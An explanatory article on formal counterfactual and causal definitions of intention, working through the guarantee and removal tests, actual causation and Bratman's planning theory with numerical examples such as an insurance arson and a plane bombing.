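# Counterfactual and causal definitions of intention in agents

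## What it means to act with an intention, and how a causal model represents it

Most actions have many effects, and an agent usually acts for the sake of only a few of them. Counterfactual and causal definitions of intention are formal tests for identifying those few. They draw on the philosophy of action and the mathematics of cause and effect, and they apply to both people and software. People are interested in them partly because deception, manipulation and blame are hard to define without referring to intention.

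*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Ordinarily, we would say that Bob intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. The guarantee test gives the same result. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome if some alternative would have been at least as good for the agent, had that alternative also been certain to bring about the outcome. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. The car's destruction is therefore a side effect, something he caused and foresaw but did not act in order to cause.

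*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a version of the test to exclude accidental misleading from its definition of deception.

### Three things called intention

The word "intention" has at least three uses. Bob lights the match with the intention of getting paid. He burns the garage intentionally, rather than by accidentally dropping a cigarette in it. And on Monday he may have intended to burn it on Friday. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins from these three uses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the field's main task as finding what unites them.

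Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. "Because I was startled" does answer a why-question, but it gives a cause of the movement, not a reason for it. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, and it does start from a question one person can ask another. Anscombe also held that an agent who accepts that an action won't produce a result cannot claim to be acting for that result. If Bob grants that burning the garage will bring no money, he has to explain the fire some other way.

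Her best-known example shows why the three uses need separating. A man pumps water to the people in a house, knowing that it is poisoned, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional, though she also doubted that a man can settle his intentions just by announcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry takes a similar pumper to poison the household intentionally, while agreeing that he did not intend the harm. The example of Bob and the car raises the same difficulty. People can argue for a long time about whether he destroyed the car "intentionally", but they can agree much more easily that he did not light the fire with the intention of destroying it.

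Anscombe did not think that intentions relate to actions as ordinary causes relate to their effects. Many philosophers of the time agreed that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, credits Donald Davidson with demolishing that consensus. His 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), divides a reason into a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, Bob wants money and believes that the fire will bring it. Davidson called this pair the primary reason and argued that it causes the action. He also held that anyone who knows the primary reason knows an intention with which the agent acted.

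Davidson argues that reasons cause actions because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Bob mildly dislikes Alice and is a little pleased to see her car destroyed. He has a reason to destroy the car, and he does destroy it, but this may be no part of why he lit the match. For Davidson, causation distinguishes the reason Bob acted on from a reason he merely had. The guarantee test is one way to make this distinction computable. It guarantees the outcome that a candidate reason favors, regardless of what the agent does, and checks whether the choice still makes sense.

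The formal work concerns the intention with which an agent acts. Ward and colleagues state this explicitly and set aside intentional action and intention for the future. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which supplied much of the formalism, defines intended actions and intended outcomes separately. An agent intended an *action* if it had a choice and expected to do at least as well by that action as by any other. A further test determines whether it intended an *outcome* of the action. For example, knowing that Bob intended to burn the garage doesn't tell us what he burned it for.

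This account leaves out intentions for the future almost entirely, which is a real limitation. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when they have not yet taken any action whose purpose we could test. Davidson himself came to think that this kind of intention was the basic one, and a rival tradition starts from the commitment to a plan.

### Building Bob's model

The guarantee test involves situations that never happened, such as Bob leaving the garage alone and getting the money anyway. A causal model lets us compute what would happen in such situations. It consists of variables for the things that can vary and equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others.

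Ward and colleagues attach no figures to Bob's case, so suppose that the insurance is worth 50 (in thousands of dollars), that the garage is worth 10 to Bob, and that the insurer would honour a claim with probability 0.8. Four variables are enough:

- *D* is Bob's decision, to burn or to leave.
- *I* is the insurance payment. It equals 50 if Bob burns the garage and the insurer honours the claim, and 0 otherwise.
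- *C* is the fate of Alice's car. It equals 1 (destroyed) if Bob burns the garage, and 0 otherwise.
- *U* is Bob's utility, a number for how good the result is by his own lights. It equals *I* if he leaves the garage alone, and *I* minus 10 if he burns it.

In the graph, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable that depends on it directly. *D* has an arrow to *I*, which has an arrow to *U*. *D* also has an arrow to *C*, but *C* has no outgoing arrow because nothing Bob cares about depends on the car. Ward and colleagues draw only these three arrows. The figures above require a fourth, from *D* to *U*, to account for the loss of the garage. The arrows never form a loop, so we can solve the equations in order, starting with *D*.

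A model of this kind, in which some variables are decisions and some are the agent's utilities, is called a structural causal influence model, or SCIM. The remaining variables, here *I* and *C*, are chance variables. A decision variable has no equation until the agent supplies one. That equation is a *policy*, a rule that gives a decision for each thing the agent might observe. Bob observes nothing, so he has only two policies, burn and leave. If a letter told him beforehand whether the insurer would honour a claim, he would have four. The best would be to burn only if the insurer would honour the claim, which would be worth 0.8 × 40 = 32 on average. The example omits the letter from here on.

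Bob cannot influence whether the insurer will pay. An assignment of values to all such background factors is a *setting*, and the choice of setting is the only source of randomness in a SCIM. Bob's model has two settings, "honours" and "refuses". The setting and the policy together determine the value of every variable. If Bob burns and the insurer honours the claim, then *I* = 50, *C* = 1 and *U* = 40. If he burns and the insurer refuses, then *I* = 0, *C* = 1 and *U* = −10.

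*Expected utility* is the average of *U* over the settings, weighted by their probabilities. Burning gives 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−10) = 30 and leaving gives 0, so Bob lights the match if he maximises expected utility.

### Forcing a variable

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value, or replaces its equation, from outside the model, and any effects carry through to the variables downstream. The guarantee test depends on the difference between intervening and observing. A passer-by who sees the burnt-out car can infer that there was probably a fire, and hence that Bob may soon be paid. But if a lorry crushes the car while the garage stands untouched, Bob gets no payment. In the model, forcing *C* to 1 does not change *I*. The test has to guarantee an outcome by intervention, because if it used observation, guaranteeing the side effect would also make the fire and the payment more likely.

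Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, place these operations on a ladder due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Prediction needs only correlations. Working out the effect of an intervention needs arrows that stand for causes. Counterfactuals, at the top, ask what would have happened given what in fact did, and they need the exact equations. Suppose Bob burns the garage and the insurer refuses to pay. That fact fixes the setting. If we keep the setting but change Bob's decision to "leave", *U* goes from −10 to 0, so he would have done better without the fire, even though it was a good bet beforehand.

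We can now calculate the guarantee test. Burning is worth 30. To test whether Bob intended the payment, we switch his decision to "leave" but replace the equation for *I* so that in each setting he receives what burning would have brought him: 50 if the insurer would honour the claim, nothing if it would refuse. Leaving is then worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, which is 10 more than burning because he keeps the garage, so he intended the payment. To test whether he intended to destroy the car, we switch his decision to "leave" and force *C* to 1. Leaving is still worth 0, which is less than 30, so by this test he did not intend the car's destruction. The full definitions add conditions for agents with several reasons and for outcomes that only some settings bring about.

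### What counts as causing an outcome

Since the definitions concern outcomes that an agent intended to cause, they also need a definition of causation. The standard one in law is the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Bob's fire passes this test for both the payment and the car.

The but-for test fails when there is a backup cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a stock example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Yet she plainly broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption.

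Part of Halpern's remedy is to add variables to the model. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, and the bottle shatters whenever Suzy or Billy throws, then their throws have identical roles in the model and no definition could distinguish them. Halpern therefore adds a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and another for whether Billy's does, with an equation by which Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.

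The rest of the remedy is a more careful test, under which an event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, both the event and the outcome happened. Second, changing the event would prevent the outcome if some set of other facts (possibly empty) were held as they actually were. Third, no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions, which stops "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle still shatters whichever actual facts we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock hit it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a variant in which Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't, so the fact to hold fixed is that he did not throw.

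Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome under their definition, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The converse is false, as the example of Alice's car shows. Their proof establishes more than the theorem states, because it satisfies the but-for test: it finds an alternative decision under which the outcome would not have occurred, without holding any other facts fixed. An agent who knows that a backup is waiting is therefore a difficult case for the definition, even though actual causation handles backups well.

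### Whose model it is

The same causal graph can represent either what an agent believes or how things are. In questions about intention, it is usually read as the agent's beliefs. The standard reason, given by Ward and colleagues, is that intentions depend on an agent's other internal states, including its beliefs and desires. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their tests to an *epistemic state*, which combines the agent's utilities with its probabilities. Those probabilities can cover uncertainty about both the setting and the equations themselves.

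Suppose Bob's insurance had lapsed a month earlier and he never noticed. The model of his beliefs would be the same, with burning the garage still worth 30, and he would still have burned it for the money. In a model of the facts, no fire could have produced a payment, so burning was worth −10. Leaving the garage alone was already better with no outcome guaranteed, so the test cannot identify an outcome he intended. A judge who used this second model would wrongly conclude that Bob did not intend to get the insurance money.

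The opposite mistake is also possible. Both papers take up a much-discussed example in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In a model of the facts, the pedestrian and the uncle are the same man. Louis wants that man dead, and his driving kills him. In Louis's own model, they are two different men, and he has no wish to hit the pedestrian.

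The factual reading is useful when nobody can inspect the agent's beliefs, as is usually the case with machine-learning systems. An observer can change the real environment so that an outcome is already secure, then watch whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues call the intention revealed by this test behavioural intention. They prove that it coincides with subjective intention if the agent departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain and is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it picks a best policy under every possible intervention. Bob, with his lapsed insurance, is not such an agent, and few real agents are. The further an agent falls short of these conditions, the less its behaviour under such changes shows about what it intended.

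When judging blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes replace the agent's own probabilities with more suitable ones. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may expect no side effects from a drug because he was too lazy to read the warning. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he would have had after reading it. This can raise his share of the blame for a patient's death without changing what he intended when he prescribed the drug.

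## Choosing between intention as a plan and intention as a reason

Suppose that on Monday Bob decides to burn down his garage on Friday, but on Wednesday the police arrest him for something else. Most people would say he intended to burn the garage. But he never lit a match, so there is no action to apply the guarantee test to. Anyone judging an agent's intentions therefore has to pick a concept of intention before running a test. An intention can be a plan the agent has settled on, or the reason for which the agent made a choice. Which concept we use makes little difference for the Bob who did burn his garage, but in other cases the verdict depends on it.

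### Bratman's planning theory

The concept of intention as a plan owes most to the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. A plan is partial when it settles some questions and leaves others open. On Monday, Bob may have decided to start a fire but not whether to use petrol or paraffin. He can fill in the details later and need not reconsider the fire in the meantime. An intention resists reconsideration because a plan that Bob reopened every hour would not help him organise his week. New information can still be a good reason to reconsider an intention.

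Intentions have three roles in this theory. They prompt reasoning about means, so Bob thinks about where to buy petrol. They rule out incompatible options, so he turns down a neighbour who wants to borrow the garage for the weekend. And they guide effort during the act, so if the match goes out, he lights another.

The demand for consistency separates intentions from desires. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls intentions *strongly consistent* if the agent could carry out all of them together in a world where the agent's beliefs are true. Someone who knows there is only time for one can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational to intend both. The demand doesn't require agents to believe that they will do what they intend. A cyclist who tends to ride home on autopilot can intend to stop at the bookstore without believing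 that he will remember to.

The three roles can also be used to recognise side effects. Bratman's example is a runner who expects a marathon to wear down his sneakers. He intends to reach the track by 9 a.m., so he works out how to get there. He does not look for ways to wear down the sneakers, or check their condition as he runs and adjust his stride to wear them down. His attitude to the wear plays none of the roles of an intention. The same test works in the example of Bob and Alice's car. If Alice parked somewhere else on Thursday, Bob would not look for a way to get the car back next to the garage.

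### What a player intends in two linked games

Bratman argues against what he calls the Simple View, that whatever a person does intentionally, the person intended to do. His argument uses video games. In the first case, a player tries to hit a target with a missile. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled and hits the target in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. In the second case, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and each game has its own target. The machines are linked so that they shut down if both targets are about to be hit. He knows that he can hit either target but not both, and there is a reward for hitting either.

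Playing both games can still be sensible. Suppose that each shot would succeed with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and that a double success always shuts down the machines. Playing one game gives a 0.3 chance of the reward, while playing both gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. So the player tries both, and he hits target 1. As before, he hit it intentionally. On the Simple View, he must therefore have intended to hit it, and since he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, he must have intended to hit that as well. But he knew that he could not hit both, so those intentions would be inconsistent and he would be irrational, which he plainly isn't. Bratman concludes that the player intended to hit neither target, and may only have intended to try for each.

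A defender of the Simple View could reply that inconsistent intentions are rational when they are useful. Bratman answers that the player needs only to try for each target, and trying doesn't require an outright intention to hit. Another reply is that the player intentionally hit *one of the targets*, not target 1 in particular. That would be right if he had fired a single shot at two targets close together. In the linked games, though, his sight of target 1 guided his shot at it, and he stopped because he saw that he had hit it.

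The guarantee test gives a different answer. Suppose the player had left both machines alone, but we guaranteed him each hit in the settings where his play would have produced it. Guaranteeing only the hits on target 1 would be worth 0.21, half of what playing is worth. Guaranteeing the hits on both targets would be worth 0.42, the same as playing. So under Ward and colleagues' full definition, he acted in order to hit target 1 in some settings and target 2 in others. No setting contains both hits, so there is no contradiction. This is compatible with Bratman's result, because the guarantee test is for acting with a further intention, which he notes his paper does not discuss.

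Bratman thinks that the runner may wear down his sneakers *intentionally*, without intending to, if they are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs. He suggests that we classify actions as intentional partly to hold people responsible for them. As with the man pumping poisoned water, neither kind of assessor could settle what the runner intended by finding that he did it intentionally.

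### Choosing a package of effects

The way people deliberate raises a related puzzle. Before deciding, Bob considers all the effects of the fire. It will probably bring him the money, and it will certainly destroy the garage and Alice's car. He then chooses all these effects together. If deciding on something means intending it, he seems to have intended all of them, including the destruction of Alice's car.

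One way out is to deny that he decided on the whole package. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, attributes versions of this answer to the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz, and objects that it gives up the very plausible idea that decisions are the conclusions of deliberation. In 1987, Bratman accepted that people choose whole packages but denied that they thereby intend each part. He applied the same distinction to a bomber who foresees civilian deaths but does not aim at them. On his view, a part is intended only if it has the roles of an intention.

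The formal definitions have the same two steps, though they sort the parts differently. They first use expected utility to score the whole package, then use the guarantee test to pick out the outcomes that explain the choice.

### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned Bratman's three roles into a logic that could serve as a specification for artificial agents. Its central notion is a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that some condition should hold if:

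- the agent believes that the condition does not hold yet;
- the agent has chosen that it should hold later; and
- the agent will not drop this choice before coming to believe either that the condition holds or that it never will.

Roughly, an intention is a persistent goal that the agent means to achieve by acting. If persistence were absolute, the agent would be a fanatic, and Bob would have to keep planning his fire even after winning the lottery. Cohen and Levesque therefore also let a goal depend on background beliefs and other goals, so Bob can drop the fire once he no longer needs the money.

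Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the logic cannot represent an agent's utilities or express counterfactuals, both of which are needed to judge what Bob intended. Without utilities, we cannot calculate which outcome made the difference to his choice, so someone has to supply his goals from the start.

Alice's car shows why the counterfactuals matter. In this logic, the futures that an agent chooses have to fit the agent's beliefs. Bob believes that the fire will destroy the car, so every future he chooses includes a destroyed car. If Alice moves the car on Thursday, he stops expecting its destruction and drops it from his chosen future, although he believes neither that it has happened nor that it never could. Its destruction therefore need not count as a persistent goal. But if Alice leaves the car where it is, Bob goes on choosing a future with a destroyed car until he sees the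 car burn, and on a literal reading of the three conditions its destruction was a persistent goal of his. Whether it should count as one depends on what he *would* have done if she had moved the car.

This logic helped start a large family of *belief-desire-intention* frameworks, which describe a software agent by listing its beliefs, its desires and the intentions it has committed to. Ward and colleagues object that such frameworks usually treat intention as a primitive instead of deriving it, and that they are hard to combine with statistical learning. A programmer who builds an agent with an explicit list of intentions can read that list, but no such list is available to someone assessing a person or a trained neural network.

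### Where the two concepts disagree

The guarantee test includes utilities and counterfactuals, but it applies only to actions the agent has chosen. In the case where the police arrested Bob on Wednesday, an assessor could still test his smaller actions. If he bought petrol on Tuesday, the assessor can ask why, and the answer is that he bought it for the fire. If he had only made up his mind, the assessor can reach a verdict using the plan concept but not the reason concept.

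In the opposite case, someone unexpectedly throws a ball at your face and you catch it. Bratman was unsure whether such a catch involves any intention, since it seems to belong to no plan. Under the guarantee test it does, because you would have had no need to put up your hand if the ball were certain to miss you anyway. Some philosophers also doubt that there is a planning state to look for. *Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the view that intending is a plan-like mental state, which it describes as overwhelmingly predominant. On its account, to act with the intention of doing something is either to do it intentionally or to fail in an attempt of the right kind, and no common mental state underlies the two.

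Ties are harder to handle if intention is a reason. In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White imagines an afternoon with time either to visit a friend north of the river or to see a Van Gogh exhibition south of it. Each is worth 10, and the trip to either subtracts 1. Crossing the river makes sense only for someone who is going on to the friend's house, so White holds that the intention matters. But he also argues that an intention cannot create value by itself. If it could, deciding to lift and rotate every square tile in your bathroom by 90 degrees would give you a reason to do it.

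Suppose you go to see Gilly. If we compare this with staying at home, the guarantee test works normally. Staying at home is worth 0, but it would be worth 10 if the visit were going to happen anyway, so you went out to see Gilly. If we compare it with going to the exhibition, no outcome counts as intended, because the exhibition is already worth 9, as much as the visit, without any guarantee. This seems correct, since you had a reason to go out but no reason to prefer Gilly to Van Gogh. However, the test leaves out that once you had settled on Gilly, you were no longer indifferent about which way to walk.

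People do stick to such choices, even when the alternative becomes easier to reach. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had 50 students steer a figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants, in as few steps as possible. The instructions warned that random drift would sometimes push the figure off course. In the last round, the program instead pushed the figure deliberately. As soon as a player's move revealed which restaurant they were heading for, it pushed the figure one cell in the opposite direction, which left the other restaurant two steps closer. Of the 50 players, 35 still carried on to their original restaurant. The researchers ran the same round 50 times with a simulated agent that maximised expected utility, and it never carried on to its original restaurant.

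Suppose a meal is worth 20, each step subtracts 1, and the push leaves a player 6 steps from the original restaurant and 4 from the other. Carrying on is then worth 14 and switching is worth 16, but the player carries on anyway. Because switching is already better with nothing guaranteed, the guarantee test comparing the two identifies no outcome that the player carried on to achieve, even though anyone watching could say where the player was going and why.

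A defender of the reason concept can give the players richer utilities here. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that persistence saves mental effort and protects a task from interference. If rethinking the route lowers a player's utility as much as three steps do, switching is worth only 13 and carrying on is the best choice after all. This may well be what happened, but an assessor who adds penalties until the behaviour looks optimal can explain almost anything, so the penalty for rethinking needs independent evidence.

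### A switch thrown for the sake of a later one

In other cases an action makes sense only in light of a later one. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, describe a runaway trolley heading for one person on the main track. A switch would divert it onto a side track, where there are five people. A second switch, on the side track before the five people, would divert it onto an empty track. An agent throws the first switch. The trolley is now heading for five people instead of one, but if the agent is going to throw the second switch, nobody will die.

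Suppose that each death costs the agent 1 and each throw of a switch costs 0.1. The possible plans are then worth the following:

| Plan | Deaths | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Throw neither switch | 1 | −1 |
| Throw only the first | 5 | −5.1 |
| Throw only the second | 1 | −1.1 |
| Throw both | 0 | −0.2 |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the removal test, which counts an outcome as intended if removing it from the decision problem would change the agent's choice. Without the person on the main track, the best plan is to throw neither switch, and without the five people, it is to throw only the first. Both removals change the choice, so the agent intended to save the one and the five. The guarantee test gives the same result. Throwing neither switch would be worth 0 if the one person were sure to survive, and throwing only the first would be worth −0.1 if the five were sure to survive, both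 better than −0.2.

Someone who looked only at the first throw, and assumed no second throw would follow, would see the agent give up 4.1 units of utility to put four more lives at risk. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues conclude, citing Bratman, that we have to judge the throw by the whole plan. They therefore expected people to find the first throw permissible, but their experiment did not include this track.

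### Whether a policy is a commitment

The two-switch track suggests that we could combine the concepts by defining intention over a whole policy, which includes the agent's later steps. Hal Ashton proposed that an agent can intend the results of its future actions only if it is committed to taking those actions. In response, Ward and colleagues claim that their definition captures this commitment because it concerns the intention with which an agent chooses its policy, and the policy already fixes the agent's future decisions.

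The claim holds for the scope of an intention, because a policy that includes the second throw allows the test to find that the agent threw the first switch to save everyone. It does not hold for the stability that Bratman had in mind. The simulated agent in the restaurant game had a complete policy, with a rule for every cell of the grid. In a cell nearer to the other restaurant, the rule was to go there, wherever the agent had been heading before. The agent followed its policy faithfully but showed none of the persistence of most human players. A policy can include persistence if the agent observes its own earlier goal, but the modeller has to add that memory, and the definition does not require it.

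The formal model also includes only one decision, which Ward and colleagues treat as the choice of an entire policy. They leave models with several decisions to future work. The agent has no later chance to reconsider, so its commitment is an assumption of the model rather than something the test could discover.

This matters when an agent changes course. Suppose a man throws the first switch, intending to throw the second as well, but then freezes. The policy he followed, throwing only the first, was worth −5.1, which is worse than doing nothing. The guarantee test yields no intended outcome for that policy, but for the policy he had settled on, it yields an intention to save everyone. An assessor has to know his plan before choosing which policy to test. Bratman's three roles suggest what evidence to look for, such as whether he was already working out how to reach the second switch in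 time, or whether he had turned down an offer of help that would have taken him elsewhere.

The reason concept is better for testing a completed action, since it separates the payment from the car with a calculation that anyone can check. The plan concept is better for an interrupted attempt or for predicting what an agent will do next. When an agent acts in several stages, an assessor may need to establish the plan first and then test the reasons for it.

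One recent measure keeps the idea of planning towards an outcome but doesn't use the agent's utilities. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) considers agents in *Markov decision processes*, models in which the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The thesis defines two quantities. *Agency* is roughly how much the choice of policy can change the probability of an event, and the *intention quotient* is how close the agent's own policy comes to the one that makes the event most likely. If the best policy for reaching an event succeeds with probability 0.9, the worst with 0.1 and the agent's own with 0.7, then agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. The thesis also gathers evidence from counterfactual variations of what the agent did, because the quotient in a single situation may not show which outcome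 the agent intended. In Bob's original situation, burning the garage is the best available policy both for getting the money and for destroying Alice's car, so his intention quotient is 1 for each.

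## Three formal definitions applied to one case

The intention quotient cannot distinguish Bob's money from Alice's car because it uses only probabilities. Three other definitions can, because they also use the agent's utilities. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg, Levine and Tenenbaum published the first in 2015, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner revised it in 2018, and Ward and colleagues revised it again in 2024. None of the three has become standard. Cano Córdoba describes a consensus definition of intention in AI as an open problem, and mentions a textbook on multiagent systems that calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

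The Law Commission of England and Wales supplies a good case for comparing them. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on the flight. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, built a causal model of the case and applied the 2015 and 2018 definitions to it. A slightly simplified version has these parts:

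- The owner's decision is to bomb the plane or to go shopping.
- The plane explodes if the owner bombs it.
- The insurer pays if the plane explodes.
- The passengers die if the plane explodes.
- The owner's utility is 100 for a payout, −10 for the deaths and 1 for a shopping trip, added together.

Ashton assumes only that the deaths have some negative utility. The −10 is an illustrative figure that describes a very callous owner. Bombing is worth 100 − 10 = 90 and shopping is worth 1, so the owner plants the bomb. English courts can convict such a person of murder under a category for virtually certain side effects, but the three definitions cover only what the owner was aiming at.

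### Removing an outcome

The 2015 definition starts with what the agent expects to happen if things go well. Let σ be the policy with the highest expected utility, and let ζ be a complete description of how things might turn out, with a value for every variable. The *best foreseen outcome* is

*F* = the ζ for which *U*(ζ) × *P*(ζ | σ) is largest,

where *U*(ζ) is the utility of ζ and *P*(ζ | σ) is its probability under the policy. Bombing can turn out in only one way here, so *F* contains an explosion, a payout and the deaths.

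An intention is a set of variables, with the values they have in *F*, that meets two conditions:

1. Removing the set from the decision problem would change the agent's best policy.
2. Removing any smaller part of the set would not.

Without the payout, bombing would be worth −10 and the owner would go shopping, so the owner intended the payout. Without the deaths, bombing would be worth 100 and the owner would still do it, so the deaths are a side effect. Removing both would change the policy, but the second condition stops the deaths from counting as intended along with the payout, because removing the payout alone is enough to change it.

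Removing the explosion is harder to define, because simply deleting it leaves the payout equation without an input. Ashton calls the original wording a little ambiguous and proposes a more exact version, in which the variable cannot take its foreseen value and the consequences follow from that. If the plane cannot explode, the insurer pays nothing and nobody dies. Bombing is then worth 0, so the owner goes shopping instead, and the explosion therefore counts as intended.

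Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a single foreseen outcome because efficient planning algorithms often plan for likely states and replan if something else happens. This causes problems when the action is a gamble. In one of Ashton's variants, the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The explosion contributes 0.015 × 90 = 1.35 to the expected value of bombing and a dud contributes 0.985 × 0 = 0, so bombing is still slightly better than shopping, and the explosion is still the best foreseen outcome.

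Adding 10 to every utility leaves the owner's preferences unchanged, because every possible result gains the same amount. But the explosion now scores 100 × 0.015 = 1.5 and the dud scores 10 × 0.985 = 9.85. The dud becomes the best foreseen outcome, so the definition implies that the owner intended not to be paid. Someone's intentions should not depend on where we put the zero of their utility scale. The 2018 and 2024 definitions avoid this problem because they only compare expected utilities with each other.

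### Guaranteeing a variable

The 2018 definition has two steps. The first finds the variables that the agent was trying to affect, and the second finds the values that the agent wanted them to take. Write EU for expected utility. An agent who does *a* *intends to affect* a variable *O* if some set of variables *O′* that includes *O* meets two conditions:

1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O′* as under *a*), for some alternative *a′* in the reference set.
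2. No smaller part of *O′* satisfies the first condition.

"With *O′* as under *a*" means that we switch the agent's action to *a′* but force the variables in *O′* to the values that *a* would have given them. The reference set contains the alternatives the assessor has chosen for comparison, and for the plane's owner the only alternative is to go shopping. The definition allows *O′* to be larger than *O* because an agent may have several reasons, each sufficient alone, and guaranteeing just one of them would leave the agent with a motive to do *a*.

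The table compares this guarantee test with the removal test.

| Outcome | If removed: bombing / shopping | If guaranteed: bombing / shopping | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | −10 / 1 | 90 / 101 | Yes |
| Deaths | 100 / 1 | 90 / −9 | No |
| Explosion | 0 / 1 | 90 / 91 | Yes |

Guaranteeing the explosion also brings about the payout and the deaths, because both depend on it. Shopping is then worth 1 + 100 − 10 = 91.

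In each row, the utility gap between bombing and shopping is the same under both tests: 11 for the payout, 99 for the deaths and 1 for the explosion. For the payout, this is because removing it lowers the utility of bombing by 100, and guaranteeing it raises the utility of shopping by 100. Apart from exact ties, the two tests agree whenever utilities are additive and only the chosen action would produce the outcome. This helps explain why Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report the same results as the 2015 definition in the standard examples.

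Ashton restates the second condition so that it covers only the smaller sets that still contain the variable in question. Under the restated condition, the owner intended to affect whether the passengers died. Guaranteeing the deaths and the payout makes shopping worth 91, which is enough to make the owner go. The only smaller set that contains the deaths is the deaths alone, and guaranteeing those is not enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own condition covers *every* smaller set. Guaranteeing the payout alone is enough, so the set containing both fails, and the deaths remain a side effect. Ashton also concludes that they are a side effect, but the restated condition doesn't support that conclusion.

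The guarantee test also involves some very strange situations. If the owner goes shopping with the payout guaranteed, the insurer pays for a plane that is still flying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign utilities to complete states of the world, so the modeller has to assign one to this state. Ashton asks whether the owner should get the utility of a payout there. Suppose a payout has a utility of 100 only if the plane has exploded. Guaranteeing the payout then leaves the utility of shopping at 1, while guaranteeing the explosion still raises it to 91. By the definition, the owner intended to blow up the plane but not to collect the money.

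That verdict is absurd, and it results from how the utility function is specified. The owner would be just as happy to have the money without an explosion, so its utility should depend only on the payout. Ashton finds this more natural to express in the diagrams of the 2015 definition, where utilities have their own variables.

### From a variable to a particular result

We may know which variable an agent wanted to affect without knowing which result the agent wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a patient with lung cancer whose only hope, as far as the doctor knows, is a dangerous operation. The doctor operates and the patient dies. The doctor meant to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the patient's death.

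Suppose the operation has a 30% chance of success, a cure is worth 100 to the doctor, the effort of operating subtracts 1, and the patient will certainly die without surgery. Operating is worth 0.3 × 100 − 1 = 29, and not operating is worth 0. If the patient would have the same outcome without surgery as with it, not operating would be worth 30, and the doctor would prefer it. So the doctor intended to affect the variable "cured or dead". The calculation is the same whether this patient lives or dies, so it does not show which of the two outcomes the doctor intended.

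The definition's second step chooses between them. An agent *intends to bring about* the value *o* of a variable *O* by doing *a* if:

1. the agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a*;
2. the agent thinks that *a* could result in *o*; and
3. no other value that *a* could result in would give the agent a higher expected utility.

A cure is better than death, so the doctor intended the cure. The plane's owner likewise intended to be paid, even if the bomb had only a 1.5% chance of working.

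The third condition is harder to defend when there are several good results. Suppose that a lottery ticket costs $1.20 and has one chance in 10 million of winning $5,000,000 and one in 20,000 of winning $20,000. If the buyer's utility is simply money, the ticket's expected net value is $0.50 + $1.00 − $1.20 = $0.30. Under the 2018 definition, the buyer intended to win only the $5,000,000, so a buyer who is delighted to win $20,000 did not intend to win it. Under the 2015 definition, the buyer intended to win the $20,000 instead, because the smaller prize has the larger product of utility and probability (about 1.0 against 0.5).

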